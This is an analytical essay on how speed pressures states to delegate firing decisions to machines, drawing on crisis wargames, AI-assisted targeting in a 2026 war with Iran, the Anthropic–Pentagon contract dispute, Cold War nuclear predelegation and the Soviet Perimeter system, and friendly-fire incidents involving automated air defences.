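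This simple version leaves out flash war, which can happen only if both sides have automated. Suppose that risk lowers each side's payoff by a further 3. Where speed is worth 3 and accident risk subtracts 1, each state's payoff when both delegate falls from −2 to −5, so a state that faces an automated rival does better to keep people in charge, which gives it −4. The claim that rivals will automate first then becomes a reason to wait. But each state would still like to be the only one to delegate, and may hurry to commit before the other does.

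### What experienced players did

States rarely know how far a rival has automated, and CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* tested how much that matters. In early 2023 its researchers ran two crisis games with 29 players, each with at least ten years' experience in national security. The players led Green State, a nuclear power whose ally, Orange State, had a maritime dispute with a nuclear rival, Purple State. The researchers randomly split them into two groups that received the same briefing, except that only one group knew Purple State's level of AI. Purple State followed a script that escalated over three rounds, from a standoff to limited strikes to attacks across the region.

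The players' overall strategy did not differ significantly between the groups. In the first round each player chose three responses from a menu of 24, and more than 60 per cent of each group combined different kinds of pressure, such as diplomacy and military moves. The groups also did not differ significantly in which part of Purple State's military network they wanted to attack, or in how likely they thought a nuclear response was. In the third round, however, the group that did not know Purple State's AI level chose significantly heavier conventional strikes, though it stayed below the nuclear threshold. Its members argued that escalating sharply would prevent something worse.

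CSIS interprets the overall result as evidence that AI is not inherently escalatory, but the design is too limited to support that conclusion. Both groups faced the same scripted rival and differed only in what they knew about it, so the games did not compare automated forces with unautomated ones. The players also discussed their decisions around a table, so nothing happened at machine speed. With so few players, only very large differences would have been detectable. For example, if 5 of 15 players in one group and 10 of 14 in the other had chosen a military response, the difference would not have been statistically significant by the usual standard.

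CSIS also argues that an algorithm trained on past crises would rarely predict war, because wars are rare. This may hold for software that advises leaders, but a weapon programmed to return fire could widen a war without predicting it. The games are more useful as evidence about secrecy. If officials respond more forcefully when they cannot tell what a rival's AI can do, governments have a reason to disclose some information about their own systems. CSIS recommends that the United States and China discuss automation before a crisis.

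### Tempo and error in Iran

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 shows what one side gains from a much faster targeting cycle. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify priority targets and help choose the weapons. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the two countries struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month.

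The 1,000 targets on the first day amount to one every 86 seconds. People could still have checked them, because they can work in parallel and much of the list may have been ready beforehand. Half an hour of checking per target would take 500 hours, or about 63 officers working eight-hour shifts, which the American military could provide. ARI considers it unclear whether analysts had the ability and capacity to assess the recommendations. Michigan Public (2026) reports that Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, had sharply scaled back the office that Congress created to prevent accidental attacks on civilians.

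On the first day, at least one American missile hit a primary school in Minab. Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults dead, according to KEYT, which adds that the Americans had believed the site was a Revolutionary Guard naval base. The available evidence blames old data more than AI:

- The Washington Post (2026) traced the strike to a probable intelligence error on the target list, and found that satellite images had shown separate entrances for the school by 2016.
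- The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that an analyst had noted that the site was a school, and that the note went unnoticed.
- Three people told CNN that officials ignored repeated warnings to check old intelligence again, for the sake of "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The targeting software itself had alerts for outdated intelligence.

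Much of this comes from unnamed sources. A preliminary American assessment found the United States at fault, but more than 120 days after the strike the government had not formally released its findings, according to AP (2026).

If CNN's sources are right, the software correctly flagged the old target data, and people in a hurry ignored the warning. An alert that staff can ignore is not a human decision point, because the strike goes ahead whether or not anyone responds. The software could instead have blocked any target with old data until a named officer confirmed it. This would have caused little delay, because officers could have checked a fixed site like a school weeks before the war. The wish for surprise explains why the strikes had to land together, but not why nobody had updated the target list.

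Crootof's *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (2026) points to earlier American errors in Afghanistan, where a 2015 strike on a medical facility killed at least 42 people and a 2021 strike killed ten civilians. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) says the outdated intelligence shows that the military did not take every feasible precaution. Such failures predate Maven, but a higher tempo multiplies them. If one entry in a thousand is wrong, a force that strikes 1,000 targets on the first day makes one mistake that day, and 13 by the time it has struck 13,000.

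Automation may also help find such errors. Some targeting experts want software to compare every entry with public services such as Google Maps and send mismatches to a person. That would make the human check better informed, provided someone has time to review the mismatches.

The tempo did not win the war either. Nearly nine months later, O'Connor writes, Iran was still striking at American forces in the region and at the few oil tankers using the Strait of Hormuz. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". One war against a much weaker opponent is little evidence of how two equally fast armies would fare. But the United States had an enormous advantage in speed, and this war should have ended quickly if speed alone decided wars.

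### The dispute over Claude

Some of the data in Maven came from Claude, a language model made by the American company Anthropic. On 27 February, the day before the war began, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, though the Pentagon had six months to phase them out.

*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes how the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon began. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon's terms had always barred lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal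 autonomous warfare reliably. The limits were purely contractual, because Anthropic could neither enforce them technically nor see how the military used the model.

Hegseth accused the company of trying to seize "veto power" over military operations. The Pentagon's chief spokesman said the department had no interest in deploying autonomous weapons but wanted to use AI for all lawful purposes. That assurance is in tension with Michael's plans for drone swarms, though SecurityWeek's *Pentagon's Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic* reports that the military is developing procedures that would allow different levels of autonomy depending on the risk.

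A hypothetical missile attack came up in the talks. Albergotti (2026) first reported it in *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon's showdown with Anthropic* (2026) gave another version. Michael told the story to Pirate Wires and described Anthropic's position in a sworn declaration to the California court.

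| Account | When | Attack | Answer attributed to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albergotti | Early December 2025 | Hypersonic missiles | Check with the company during the attack |
| The Philadelphia Inquirer | January 2026 | One intercontinental missile | Call and we would work it out |
| Pirate Wires | No date | Hypersonic barrage, 90 seconds to act | An exception, but call every time |
| Michael's declaration | 4 December 2025 | No attack described | Call in real time for an exception |

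Anthropic said it was "patently false" that it would require such a call, and that every version of its proposed contract allowed missile defence. Michael replied that 20 people in the room could confirm the exchange. The accounts disagree about the date and the weapon, but Anthropic's published denials concern Amodei's answer, not whether Michael asked the question. The California judge found no evidence that the company had sought any role in operational decisions beyond its usage policies.

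The hypothetical is a poor argument for removing the limits, because militaries have long automated this kind of defence and Anthropic says it had agreed to allow it. Michael's broader complaint, that officials would have to imagine every future emergency and negotiate an exception for each, is more persuasive. A contract could still contain one general exception for defence against incoming missiles, which nobody would have to request during an attack. Deciding who should write such rules is harder. Albergotti cites an argument in Lawfare, a legal publication, that Congress should set them instead of leaving a defence secretary to bargain with a company.

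Courts have reached different results under different laws. In August a California judge ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic by labelling it a supply chain risk. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation by two votes to one (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse military tasks. *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports the dissenting judge's warning that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label. *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company has requested a rehearing by the full court. If the ruling stands, a supplier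 that insists on human control will have less bargaining power, and any limit will depend more on the government's own rules.

### From conventional strikes to nuclear decisions

Fast conventional fighting could force a nuclear decision even if only people can make that decision. Many radars, satellites and command posts serve both conventional and nuclear forces, and a campaign at the pace of the first day in Iran could hit most of them within hours. In the third round of the CSIS games, Purple State struck Green State's intelligence satellites, early-warning radars and bomber bases, and threatened to use nuclear weapons if Green State struck back. A president who lost warning satellites this way would have even less time to decide whether to launch silo missiles, and would also have to judge whether the strikes were the start of a nuclear attack.

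An error on the target list could have the same effect. The wrong entry in Iran was a school, but in a nuclear-armed country it might be a bunker from which officers control nuclear missiles, and the enemy would have no reason to believe the strike was a mistake.

Trying to slow a fast opponent carries a similar danger. The players who knew Purple State's level of AI discussed attacking its decision-support systems, partly to give people time to respond. Others worried that cutting communications would leave the rival's algorithms working from outdated information. CSIS warns that blinding an enemy could set off a dead hand, if the enemy has one.

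Commanders could reduce these risks without giving up speed elsewhere by barring automated systems from selecting warning radars, nuclear command posts and missile bases as targets, and by requiring a named senior officer to approve each strike on one. Large radars and bunkers do not move, so commanders would rarely lose the target because of the delay.

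## What happened to nuclear decision points when warning time fell

The Cold War has already tested the claim that shorter warning forces people out of the decision. Warning time for an attack on the United States fell from hours to minutes in under ten years, and Soviet leaders later feared that theirs would be even shorter. When warning time shrinks, a state can keep a human decision point unchanged, move it to a lower rank, narrow it by giving the same person less time or worse options, or remove it.

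### Bombers and Eisenhower's advance permission

In the early and middle 1950s the main threat to American cities came from Soviet bombers. The Distant Early Warning Line, a chain of radars across Arctic Alaska and Canada, lay about 3,000 km north of Chicago, a distance that a jet bomber flying at 900 km an hour would take more than three hours to cover. In a study posted by the National Security Archive, analysts for the National Security Council were confident that this left "adequate time" for decisions. Since Harry Truman's presidency, the rule had been that only the president could order the use of a nuclear weapon.

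Dwight Eisenhower began to share the power to authorise nuclear use in the mid-1950s. He started with air defence, where the people firing the weapons had much less time than the president. A bomber may be on radar for hours but within range of a fighter or missile battery for only minutes. According to the National Security Archive, presidents were willing to authorise "almost automatic" use of nuclear weapons against incoming bombers, while trying to prevent impulsive use elsewhere.

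In May 1957 Eisenhower extended commanders' advance permission to use nuclear weapons to include retaliation. The detailed instructions stayed secret until *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (Burr, 2001) published most of the text. They allowed the heads of Strategic Air Command and of American forces in Europe and the Atlantic, among others, to use nuclear weapons if they had no time or no means to reach the president. The attacks that would justify this included a nuclear attack on the United States, a missile fired at it from a submarine, and a major assault on an overseas region with large American forces. The permission lapsed as soon as a commander could reach the president or a successor.

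The overseas provisions were the riskiest. They mostly did not distinguish between nuclear and conventional attacks, so the American commander in Europe could have used nuclear weapons first if Soviet-led forces had overrun American troops in West Germany with tanks.

Eisenhower kept tightening the draft so that nobody would assume the authority "through accident or misinformation". At a meeting in June 1958 he said that delegating to a "local commander would be getting pretty far out", though he accepted that the need for speed might require more delegation. He wanted only six or seven top commanders to read the instructions, and each had to certify that he had shown them to no one. His secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, worried that allies would learn of the instructions and try to restrict American weapons or expel American forces.

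Eisenhower moved the decision down to commanders who were still very senior. Short warning explains only part of this. Three hours is long enough for a president to order retaliation against bombers, so the permission to retaliate was mainly a precaution in case the president was dead or the telephone line was broken. Time pressure explains the air-defence permission and the provision for missiles fired from submarines much better.

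### Missiles that nobody could recall

Around 1960, intercontinental missiles cut the flight time to about 30 minutes. The Ballistic Missile Early Warning System, a set of large northern radars, would detect them only about 15 minutes before impact, which left American leaders less than a tenth of the warning they had against bombers. The Council's analysts thought this was hardly enough time to assess an attack, decide and send orders. They noted that a commander can recall a bomber but not a missile, and called it "essential" to avoid launching missiles on a false warning.

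Under Strategic Air Command's "fail-safe" rule, bomber crews could take off on a warning, fly towards the Soviet Union and turn back at a set point unless they received an order to attack. Officers could therefore act on a doubtful warning without starting a war, and the president gained hours to decide while the bombers were in the air.

The Air Force went further with airborne alert, keeping about a dozen B-52s armed with hydrogen bombs in the air at all times for much of the 1960s so that some bombers would survive even if no warning came. This gave presidents more time to decide, but it also led to more nuclear accidents. The National Security Archive's *Alerts, Crises, and DEFCONs* describes memos from 1959 in which Canadian officials grew anxious about armed flights over their country. B-52s crashed at Palomares in Spain in 1966 and near Thule in Greenland in 1968, and conventional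 explosives in their bombs scattered plutonium. The Air Force ended the armed flights after the second crash.

Robert McNamara, defence secretary from 1961, told a senator that 15 minutes would be enough to assess a warning, confer with the president, send the order, and launch the alert bombers and some of the early missiles. But he opposed launching missiles on warning. According to the National Security Archive, General Bernard Schriever argued for warning satellites because they would make launch on warning possible. A witness recalled that McNamara was "furious" and ruled out launch on warning for as long as he and Kennedy held office, even if the alternative was to build 10,000 Minuteman missiles so that enough would survive. In August 1962 he rejected the satellites, partly because hardened silos had made early warning less important.

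Other officials supported the same limit for years. In 1968, planners at Strategic Air Command worried that Soviet submarine missiles might explode above the silos and keep the American missiles from launching. They thought "fire on warning" was the best military answer but "politically unacceptable", though they expected the objections to weaken. The Nixon White House wanted to dismiss the idea as "dangerous and irresponsible", partly because half the initial reports from one type of radar were false.

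Policy therefore still required the president's decision, but practice did not always match it. In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, the Air Force secretary told Kennedy that safety measures meant the first Minutemen in Montana would take hours to launch, but crews could have launched them at once. Blair recalled practising launch on warning a hundred times as a Minuteman officer between 1972 and 1974.

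Shorter warning did keep one group of leaders, the British, from gaining a guaranteed say in the decision to use nuclear weapons. In 1958 Harold Macmillan, the British prime minister, asked Eisenhower to agree on a procedure for deciding on nuclear retaliation. An American official replied in a memo that consultation would be impossible once bombs were falling, but that there "might be time" for it if sensors detected an incoming attack. The agreement reached that June left the decision to "the circumstances at the time".

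### Silos that might not survive

Fears for American silos in the late 1970s arose because Soviet missiles had become more accurate, not faster. Warning time had increased, because satellites gave nearly 30 minutes, twice as long as the radars did.

Officials had publicly rejected the obvious answer, launching before the Soviet missiles landed. In May 1970 Gerard Smith, the chief American arms negotiator, told Soviet delegates that the defence secretary hoped no administration would ever adopt launch on warning. By the mid-1970s the White House preferred to leave Moscow unsure what it would do. Brent Scowcroft, Gerald Ford's national security adviser, thought it "not to our disadvantage if we appear irrational". The Air Force planned to show that it could launch on a satellite warning by firing a test missile, but the Pentagon cancelled the demonstration.

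A 1978 Pentagon study under Jimmy Carter concluded that being able to launch under attack might deter the Soviet Union, but that a president "shouldn't, as a matter of policy, have to" decide in a few minutes. It also noted that if the president could not be reached, someone else with the authority and knowledge would have to take over almost instantly. Harold Brown, the defence secretary, accepted the option as an interim measure, and it entered the war plan on 1 October 1979. It used only silo missiles at first, and planners added bombers and submarine missiles during the 1980s.

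William Odom, the White House aide who later reported on the NORAD false alarm, tried to have the option cancelled. He argued that the sensors were "just not good enough" to show that the silos were under attack, and that the option mostly targeted empty Soviet silos. His memo probably went no further than his boss. The false alarm came a few weeks later, on 9 November, and partly weakened his argument because the sensors exposed the error.

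This decision point narrowed. The procedure still required the president's approval, and he could still refuse to launch, but the staff now had a prepared option that expired within minutes. Reagan's 1981 directive said that the United States would not "rely on" launch on warning in an irrevocable manner, but that Soviet planners should remain very uncertain about how the country would respond. It also called for the country to be ready to launch its recallable bombers on warning, as in the 1960s.

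A mid-1981 Pentagon report provides the best available test of the argument for automation, because it describes a case in which people clearly had too little time. In one scenario, Soviet submarines attacked the command system first, and American officers had 3.5 minutes between the first missile leaving the water and the first strikes. No combination of equipment and procedure would have let them assess the attack, decide how to respond and issue the order in that time. The Reagan administration spent money on command networks that could survive an attack, rather than handing the launch decision to a machine as the argument implied it should. It could do so partly because it had submarines that could fire later, and partly because commanders probably still held advance permission to retaliate.

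### Pershing II and the fear of losing Moscow

The Pershing II missiles that reached West Germany in November 1983 had an official range of 1,800 km, which a ballistic missile covers in about ten minutes. That was about 200 km short of Moscow, but Soviet officials did not believe the figure.

The flight time mattered because of how the Soviet warning system worked. Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Soviet missile forces, described the system to an American interviewer in 1992, in testimony collected in *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995). He said the military did not count a satellite warning as confirmed until radars had plotted the attack's course, about 14 minutes before impact. An order took 13 seconds to reach the launch sites and the missiles needed about a minute to get ready, so leaders had more than ten minutes to decide.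 A Pershing II's entire flight to Moscow would have taken less than those 14 minutes.

Vitalii Kataev, a Communist Party defence official who joined the interview, said that Pershing II could not reach most Soviet missiles, so he thought its only possible target was the leadership in Moscow. He also worried that the Americans would have to fire the missiles early in a war to avoid losing them to advancing Soviet-led troops. His department regarded the early 1980s as a "pre-wartime period" and kept someone on duty every night. According to the National Security Archive (2018), KGB chairman Yuri Andropov declared in 1981 that the agency's main objective was not to miss preparations for a nuclear strike.

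Soviet leaders therefore feared losing the people who could give the order more than losing the weapons. Perimeter addressed that fear, but Pershing II was not the reason it was built. *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993) dates Perimeter to the 1970s, and Korobushin said the Soviet Union had by 1977 developed a system for ordering launches from the air. The Pershing II deployment may have sped up the work.

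### What Perimeter automated

The system stays inactive until somebody switches it on. In a crisis, the General Staff sends part of the codes that unlock the missiles to a radio bunker, in what Blair calls a "fail deadly" message. The system then acts only if its sensors for light, radiation, ground shock and air pressure detect nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and its communications links with the leadership have failed.

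If both conditions hold, special rockets take off and broadcast launch orders over the missile fields for 20 to 50 minutes. Silo missiles can launch without any action by their crews, and Blair writes that truck-mounted ones can too. Blair traced how the parts worked together in a test on 13 November 1984. A simulated war room in Leningrad signalled a radio station near Moscow, which ordered a rocket to launch from Kapustin Yar in southern Russia. The rocket relayed the order to an SS-18 missile in Kazakhstan, which flew to a test range in Kamchatka.

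The sources disagree about whether anyone makes a decision between the sensors and the rockets.

| Account | What gives the final order |
|---|---|
| Korobushin, interviewed in 1992 | The sensors; nobody needs to push a button |
| Blair, 1993 | The equipment, with a small team carrying out mechanical procedures |
| Viktor Surikov, a missile designer, interviewed in 1993 | Not the sensors; the General Staff's chief rejected an automatic trigger |
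| *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces* | A person in the central command centre or a reserve one |
| David Hoffman's *The Dead Hand*, as reviewed in The Independent | Fairly junior duty officers in a bunker |

Surikov's account, also recorded by Hines and colleagues, is the most specific. He said his team designed the automatic trigger, the party secretary for military industry approved it, and Marshal Sergei Akhromeev then rejected it on General Korobushin's advice. Nine months before Surikov's interview, Korobushin had told the same interviewer that the automatic system existed. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces* describes an original plan for the rockets to launch automatically unless someone stopped a countdown, and reports that the designers' superiors rejected it because of the danger that nobody would be able to stop the countdown.

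The Independent's *The Dead Hand by David E Hoffman* likewise reports that the Soviet Union dropped the fully automatic version and introduced Perimeter in 1985. *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems* (Ryabikhin, 2019) dates the introduction to 1986, citing the Russian defence ministry. RAND calls the system automated and says it allows a launch without real-time commands from national leaders, which would be true with or without a duty officer.

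The evidence favours the view that Perimeter needed a human order, though less strongly than the number of accounts suggests, because some of them share a source. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces* relies partly on published work by Valery Yarynich, a Soviet colonel who had worked on Perimeter, and Hoffman also drew on him. Surikov is an independent witness and had no obvious reason to play down his own invention. Korobushin may have been describing the rejected design. He may also have wanted Americans to believe that killing the Soviet leadership would achieve nothing, since he brought up the system when asked about an American directive that threatened Soviet command posts.

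It is less clear how much the duty crew could decide. Engadget's *The Soviets once tasked an AI with our mutually assured destruction*, an excerpt from a book on AI, describes the decision as left to "a lowly bunker officer". The officer would know that the sensors had registered explosions and that nobody was answering. He or she could refuse to launch, and might hesitate if no shock had reached the bunker. But the officer could not ask anyone outside what had happened, and the higher command had already given its permission. Blair's phrase "mechanical procedures" suggests that planners did not expect the crew to deliberate.

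Perimeter moved the leader's decision to a much lower rank and removed the missile crews' part. An American commander with advance permission to retaliate had more seniority, more staff and probably more information than the officers who would decide under Perimeter. Blair writes that American commanders could also act on lost communications and signs of nuclear explosions, so the conditions for retaliating were nearly the same on both sides.

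Perimeter may also have protected the leader's decision from time pressure. Yarynich, who according to West Hawaii Today (2012) worked to perfect a "partially automatic" system, defended it to an American journalist. In History News Network's *Russians had an actual Doomsday Machine*, he calls it "very, very nice" because it removes "unique responsibility" from politicians and the military. A Soviet leader who received an unclear warning could switch Perimeter on and wait. The staff could switch it off if the warning was false and no explosions followed, but if the attack was real, retaliation would follow even if the leader had died. Without Perimeter, the leader might have felt obliged to launch before the missiles landed.

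### Why the last human step survived

| Episode | Warning time | Decision point | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bombers, 1950s | Over 3 hours, but minutes for air-defence crews | President's order | Moved to a lower rank in emergencies |
| Intercontinental missiles, around 1960 | About 15 minutes | President's order | Kept |
| Vulnerable silos, late 1970s | Nearly 30 minutes, or 3.5 in the worst case | President's choice to wait | Narrowed |
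| Pershing II, 1983 | About 10 minutes | Soviet leader's order | Moved to a lower rank if the leader was cut off |
| | | Missile crews' part | Removed when Perimeter gives the order |

Shorter warning times did not consistently lead to delegation. Delegation occurred in the case with the longest warning, while the president kept the decision under the 15-minute warning of 1960. Governments delegated when they expected to lose their leader or their communications links, as critics of the 2019 proposal would have predicted. Vulnerable weapons shortened the president's deadline but did not transfer the decision to anyone else.

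No government is known to have removed the last person from the launch decision, partly for fear of false alarms and partly because leaders wanted to keep control. Eisenhower edited the instructions himself, and Soviet designers made it impossible to issue a launch order unless the warning system had first registered an attack. To strike first, the supreme commander and the defence minister would have had to order officers to create that signal by hand. Leaders may also have found the decision frightening. The National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (2009) repeats a general's recollection that Leonid Brezhnev "trembled" when asked to push a button in a 1972 exercise and wanted to know whether it was definitely an exercise.

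But both motives were present in every episode, so they cannot explain why some decisions moved and others did not. The alternatives available to each government explain more. The United States gained time with recallable bombers, hardened silos, submarines and better communications. Soviet leaders had less confidence in their equipment. Surikov said informed officials doubted the missiles and command links could survive an attack, and that the Soviet Union therefore planned to strike first in a crisis. Korobushin denied this and said the control system was built to launch once an attack was confirmed. On either account, the Soviet Union doubted it would survive an attack and went further towards automation than the United States.

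Automation also advanced in less noticed parts of the process. Ryabikhin reports that the Soviet satellite warning system was originally meant to include a channel in which operators judged the images themselves, but that its builders later removed it. The chief designers argued that experts had written and tested the algorithm, while operators had less training and were subject to their emotions. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces* adds that if the satellites reported enough launches, the alarm might go to the highest level without duty officers confirming it, although they would still assess it. So the process could lose a human check on whether an attack was real even though a person still decided whether to retaliate.

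The record partly supports the view that humans will give up control one step at a time, but several of the steps were reversed. The Air Force gave up armed airborne alert in 1968, and the NORAD commander lost the authority to use nuclear air-defence weapons in 1992. Both reversals came after the threat had changed or the drawbacks had become obvious. Launch under attack, which costs little and rarely makes news, is still in the American war plan.

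### Luck and secrecy

Secrecy made human control look more complete than it was. Someone who studied the question in 1975 would have concluded that American presidents had kept the decision to use nuclear weapons to themselves. Scholars first mentioned the predelegation instructions in print in 1983, and the National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998) published the first documents. When a government panel released the instructions in 2001, the Pentagon's representative had parts withheld because they related to current war plans. Blair also wrote that, contrary to popular belief, both militaries held all the codes they needed to order an all-out attack without their presidents.

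Perimeter stayed officially secret for longer. The commander of Russia's missile forces confirmed in a 2011 newspaper interview that it was on duty. Ryabikhin says its characteristics are still officially unknown and mentions unconfirmed reports that its central software uses AI. If Russia had since removed the duty officers from the system, outsiders would probably not know.

The record is also biased because only a world that avoided nuclear war could leave one. Suppose a government had a 50% chance of removing the last human decision, and that removing it would have caused an accidental war half the time. Only a third of the histories that anyone survived to write would then include a removal. That bias weakens the inference that governments are reluctant to automate, but the chance of disaster would have to be much higher to erase that inference. The documents also show the reluctance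 directly, in the objections of McNamara, of the Carter officials and, if Surikov remembered correctly, of Akhromeev and Korobushin.

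## Air and missile defence, where approval became supervision

Governments have been much more willing to let machines fire at incoming aircraft and missiles than to let them launch nuclear weapons. The crew of a ship or missile battery once had to approve every shot. Since about 1980, more and more crews have been able to switch their weapons to automatic and keep only the power to veto a shot. Short decision time was the main reason, so air and missile defence is the best example for the argument that speed forces people out of firing decisions.

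### What the crew still decides

Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun with its own radars, is the simplest of the American systems. In automatic mode it searches for objects, calculates from their speed and heading whether they threaten the ship, fires, and corrects its aim by tracking its own shells. It does not check whether a target is friendly. In a 1996 exercise, a Japanese destroyer's Phalanx shot down an American aircraft that was towing the practice target. The two crew members ejected and survived.

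Aegis, the combat system on American cruisers and destroyers, gives the captain more choice. Before a fight, officers can write rules such as "engage any object approaching from this direction, below this height and above this speed". Depending on the setting, Aegis recommends a shot and waits, carries out most of the steps once a person has decided to fire, or fires at everything that fits the rules unless someone stops it. A separate switch disables the missiles.

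Patriot, the US Army's main defence against aircraft and shorter-range ballistic missiles, allows a crew to let the computer fire at ballistic missiles while still approving each shot at an aircraft.

The times in the table assume a cruise missile flying at 300 metres a second and a ballistic missile falling at 2 km a second. The Patriot figure also assumes detection at 100 km, interception at 20 km and 15 seconds for the interceptor to get there.

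| System | What the crew controls in automatic mode | Time to decide on one missile |
|---|---|---|
| Phalanx | When to switch it on, and a hold-fire button | About 5 seconds within the gun's reach |
| Aegis | The firing rules, when they apply, and the switch that disables the missiles | About a minute for a missile first seen at the horizon, less the interceptor's flight |
| Patriot | Which kinds of target the computer may engage, and a veto | About 25 seconds |

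Twenty-five seconds is enough to approve one shot, but if ten missiles arrive together it leaves 2.5 seconds for each.

### Two ships in the Persian Gulf

On 17 May 1987, during the Iran-Iraq War, an Iraqi aircraft fired two Exocet missiles at the American frigate USS Stark and killed 37 sailors. The crew had followed the aircraft on radar and had about two minutes between the first launch and the first impact, but they fired nothing. The Phalanx gun was on standby, and because it stood at the stern, the ship's structure blocked its view of the missiles. The captain would have had to turn the ship as well as switch on the gun. Iraq was not an enemy of the United States, and nobody on board expected an attack.

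The Navy then encouraged its captains to defend themselves earlier. On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes, which was fighting Iranian gunboats, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. The captain decided to fire a little under four minutes after learning of the aircraft. Aegis recorded the aircraft climbing and transmitting a civilian code, but members of the crew reported a fighter descending towards the ship, and the captain approved the shot based on their reports.

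The Stark's crew left their automatic weapon, the Phalanx, off, and the Vincennes's crew decided to fire themselves, so neither disaster was a failure of automatic fire. The attack on the Stark is the stronger argument for automation, although a Phalanx left on automatic all day in a busy gulf would eventually have threatened a friendly aircraft.

The two cases also show how much the right decision depends on what else is in the sky. Let *p* be the chance that an approaching object is an attacker. Counting only lives, and supposing that an unanswered attack kills 37 people, firing saves more lives than it costs when

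*p* × 37 > (1 − *p*) × (people killed if the object is harmless)

If a mistake would mean shooting down a friendly jet with two people on board, the crew should fire once the probability that the object is hostile passes about 5 per cent. If it would mean shooting down an airliner carrying 290, they should wait until that probability passes 89 per cent. A crew that is 60 per cent sure the object is hostile should therefore fire in the first case and hold fire in the second. A computer can apply either threshold, but someone has to know whether the ship is near an airline route and set the rules to match.

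Keeping a person in the loop doesn't help much when that person has very little time and poor information. In January 2020 an Iranian air-defence crew shot down a Ukrainian airliner near Tehran, killing 176 people. Iranian commanders said the operator mistook it for a cruise missile, could not reach his superiors and had ten seconds to decide. Iran had fired missiles at American forces hours earlier and expected a reply, and civil aviation authorities could have prevented the shootdown by closing the airspace.

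### The Patriot shootings of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March one destroyed a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait and killed both crew members. On 2 April another destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot. Between these two incidents, a Patriot radar was tracking an American F-16 when the F-16's pilot fired at the radar.

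The computer classed the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars. The Tornado did not answer the battery's electronic request to identify itself, and the battery's crew fired in self-defence. The British inquiry found that the crew had about a minute to decide, and that the computer would probably have changed its classification if they had waited. It also found that their training had focused on general threats and not on recognising false alarms. ARI's figure of ten seconds or less does not fit this case, because the crew had time to doubt the computer, though they had little reason to.

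The F/A-18's case was closer to a pure failure of automatic fire. By Paul Scharre's account, the computer displayed a ballistic missile that did not exist, and officers ordered the battery to ready its launchers, meaning only to prepare. But the battery was in automatic mode, so once the launchers were ready, it fired without anyone on the crew choosing to shoot at that moment.

The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, published a review of Patriot's performance in 2005. The system had engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, and in the same weeks coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights past some 60 Patriot units. Patriot wrongly destroyed two aircraft, an error rate of about 0.005 per cent of flights. But because real missiles were so rare, those aircraft made up 18 per cent of the 11 objects concerned. The same problem of rare attacks and frequent false alarms makes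 warning of nuclear attack difficult. The board found that Patriot operated largely automatically and that crews learned to trust the software, which might suit a heavy missile attack but did not suit a sky full of friendly aircraft. It recommended giving operators more control.

John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist, spent years studying why the crews had not caught the errors. He found that some of the misclassifications had already appeared in testing, but neither the software nor the training took enough account of them. He also argued that automated systems need more skilled crews, not less skilled ones as commanders had assumed, because a supervisor has to know when the computer is likely to be wrong and learns little about that from watching it work correctly. People are also poor at staying alert for hours when nothing happens.

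His remedies were to redesign the crew's role around supervision and to train crews much more thoroughly, neither of which requires more time to decide. The West Point cadets give his view some support, because they were much better at the task than the public and also better at resisting wrong AI advice. But it is easier to stay alert during a laboratory task with an error every few rounds than in a battery that may go months without one.

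### The Red Sea and Ukraine

From late 2023, the Houthi movement in Yemen fired drones, cruise missiles and ballistic missiles at ships in the Red Sea. The American admiral commanding naval forces in the region estimated that a captain had 9 to 15 seconds to decide whether to shoot at a ballistic missile. In January 2024 a cruise missile came within about a mile of the destroyer USS Gravely before the ship's Phalanx, the type of gun that had failed to protect the USS Stark, destroyed it.

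In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 that was returning to its aircraft carrier, and fired at a second. Both crew members of the first jet ejected safely. The Gettysburg's crew had mistaken the jets for cruise missiles after hours of Houthi attacks. A captain approved the shot, as on the Vincennes. The Navy's investigators faulted the captain's decision, but also found weaknesses in the systems for identifying aircraft and in how the ships had trained together.

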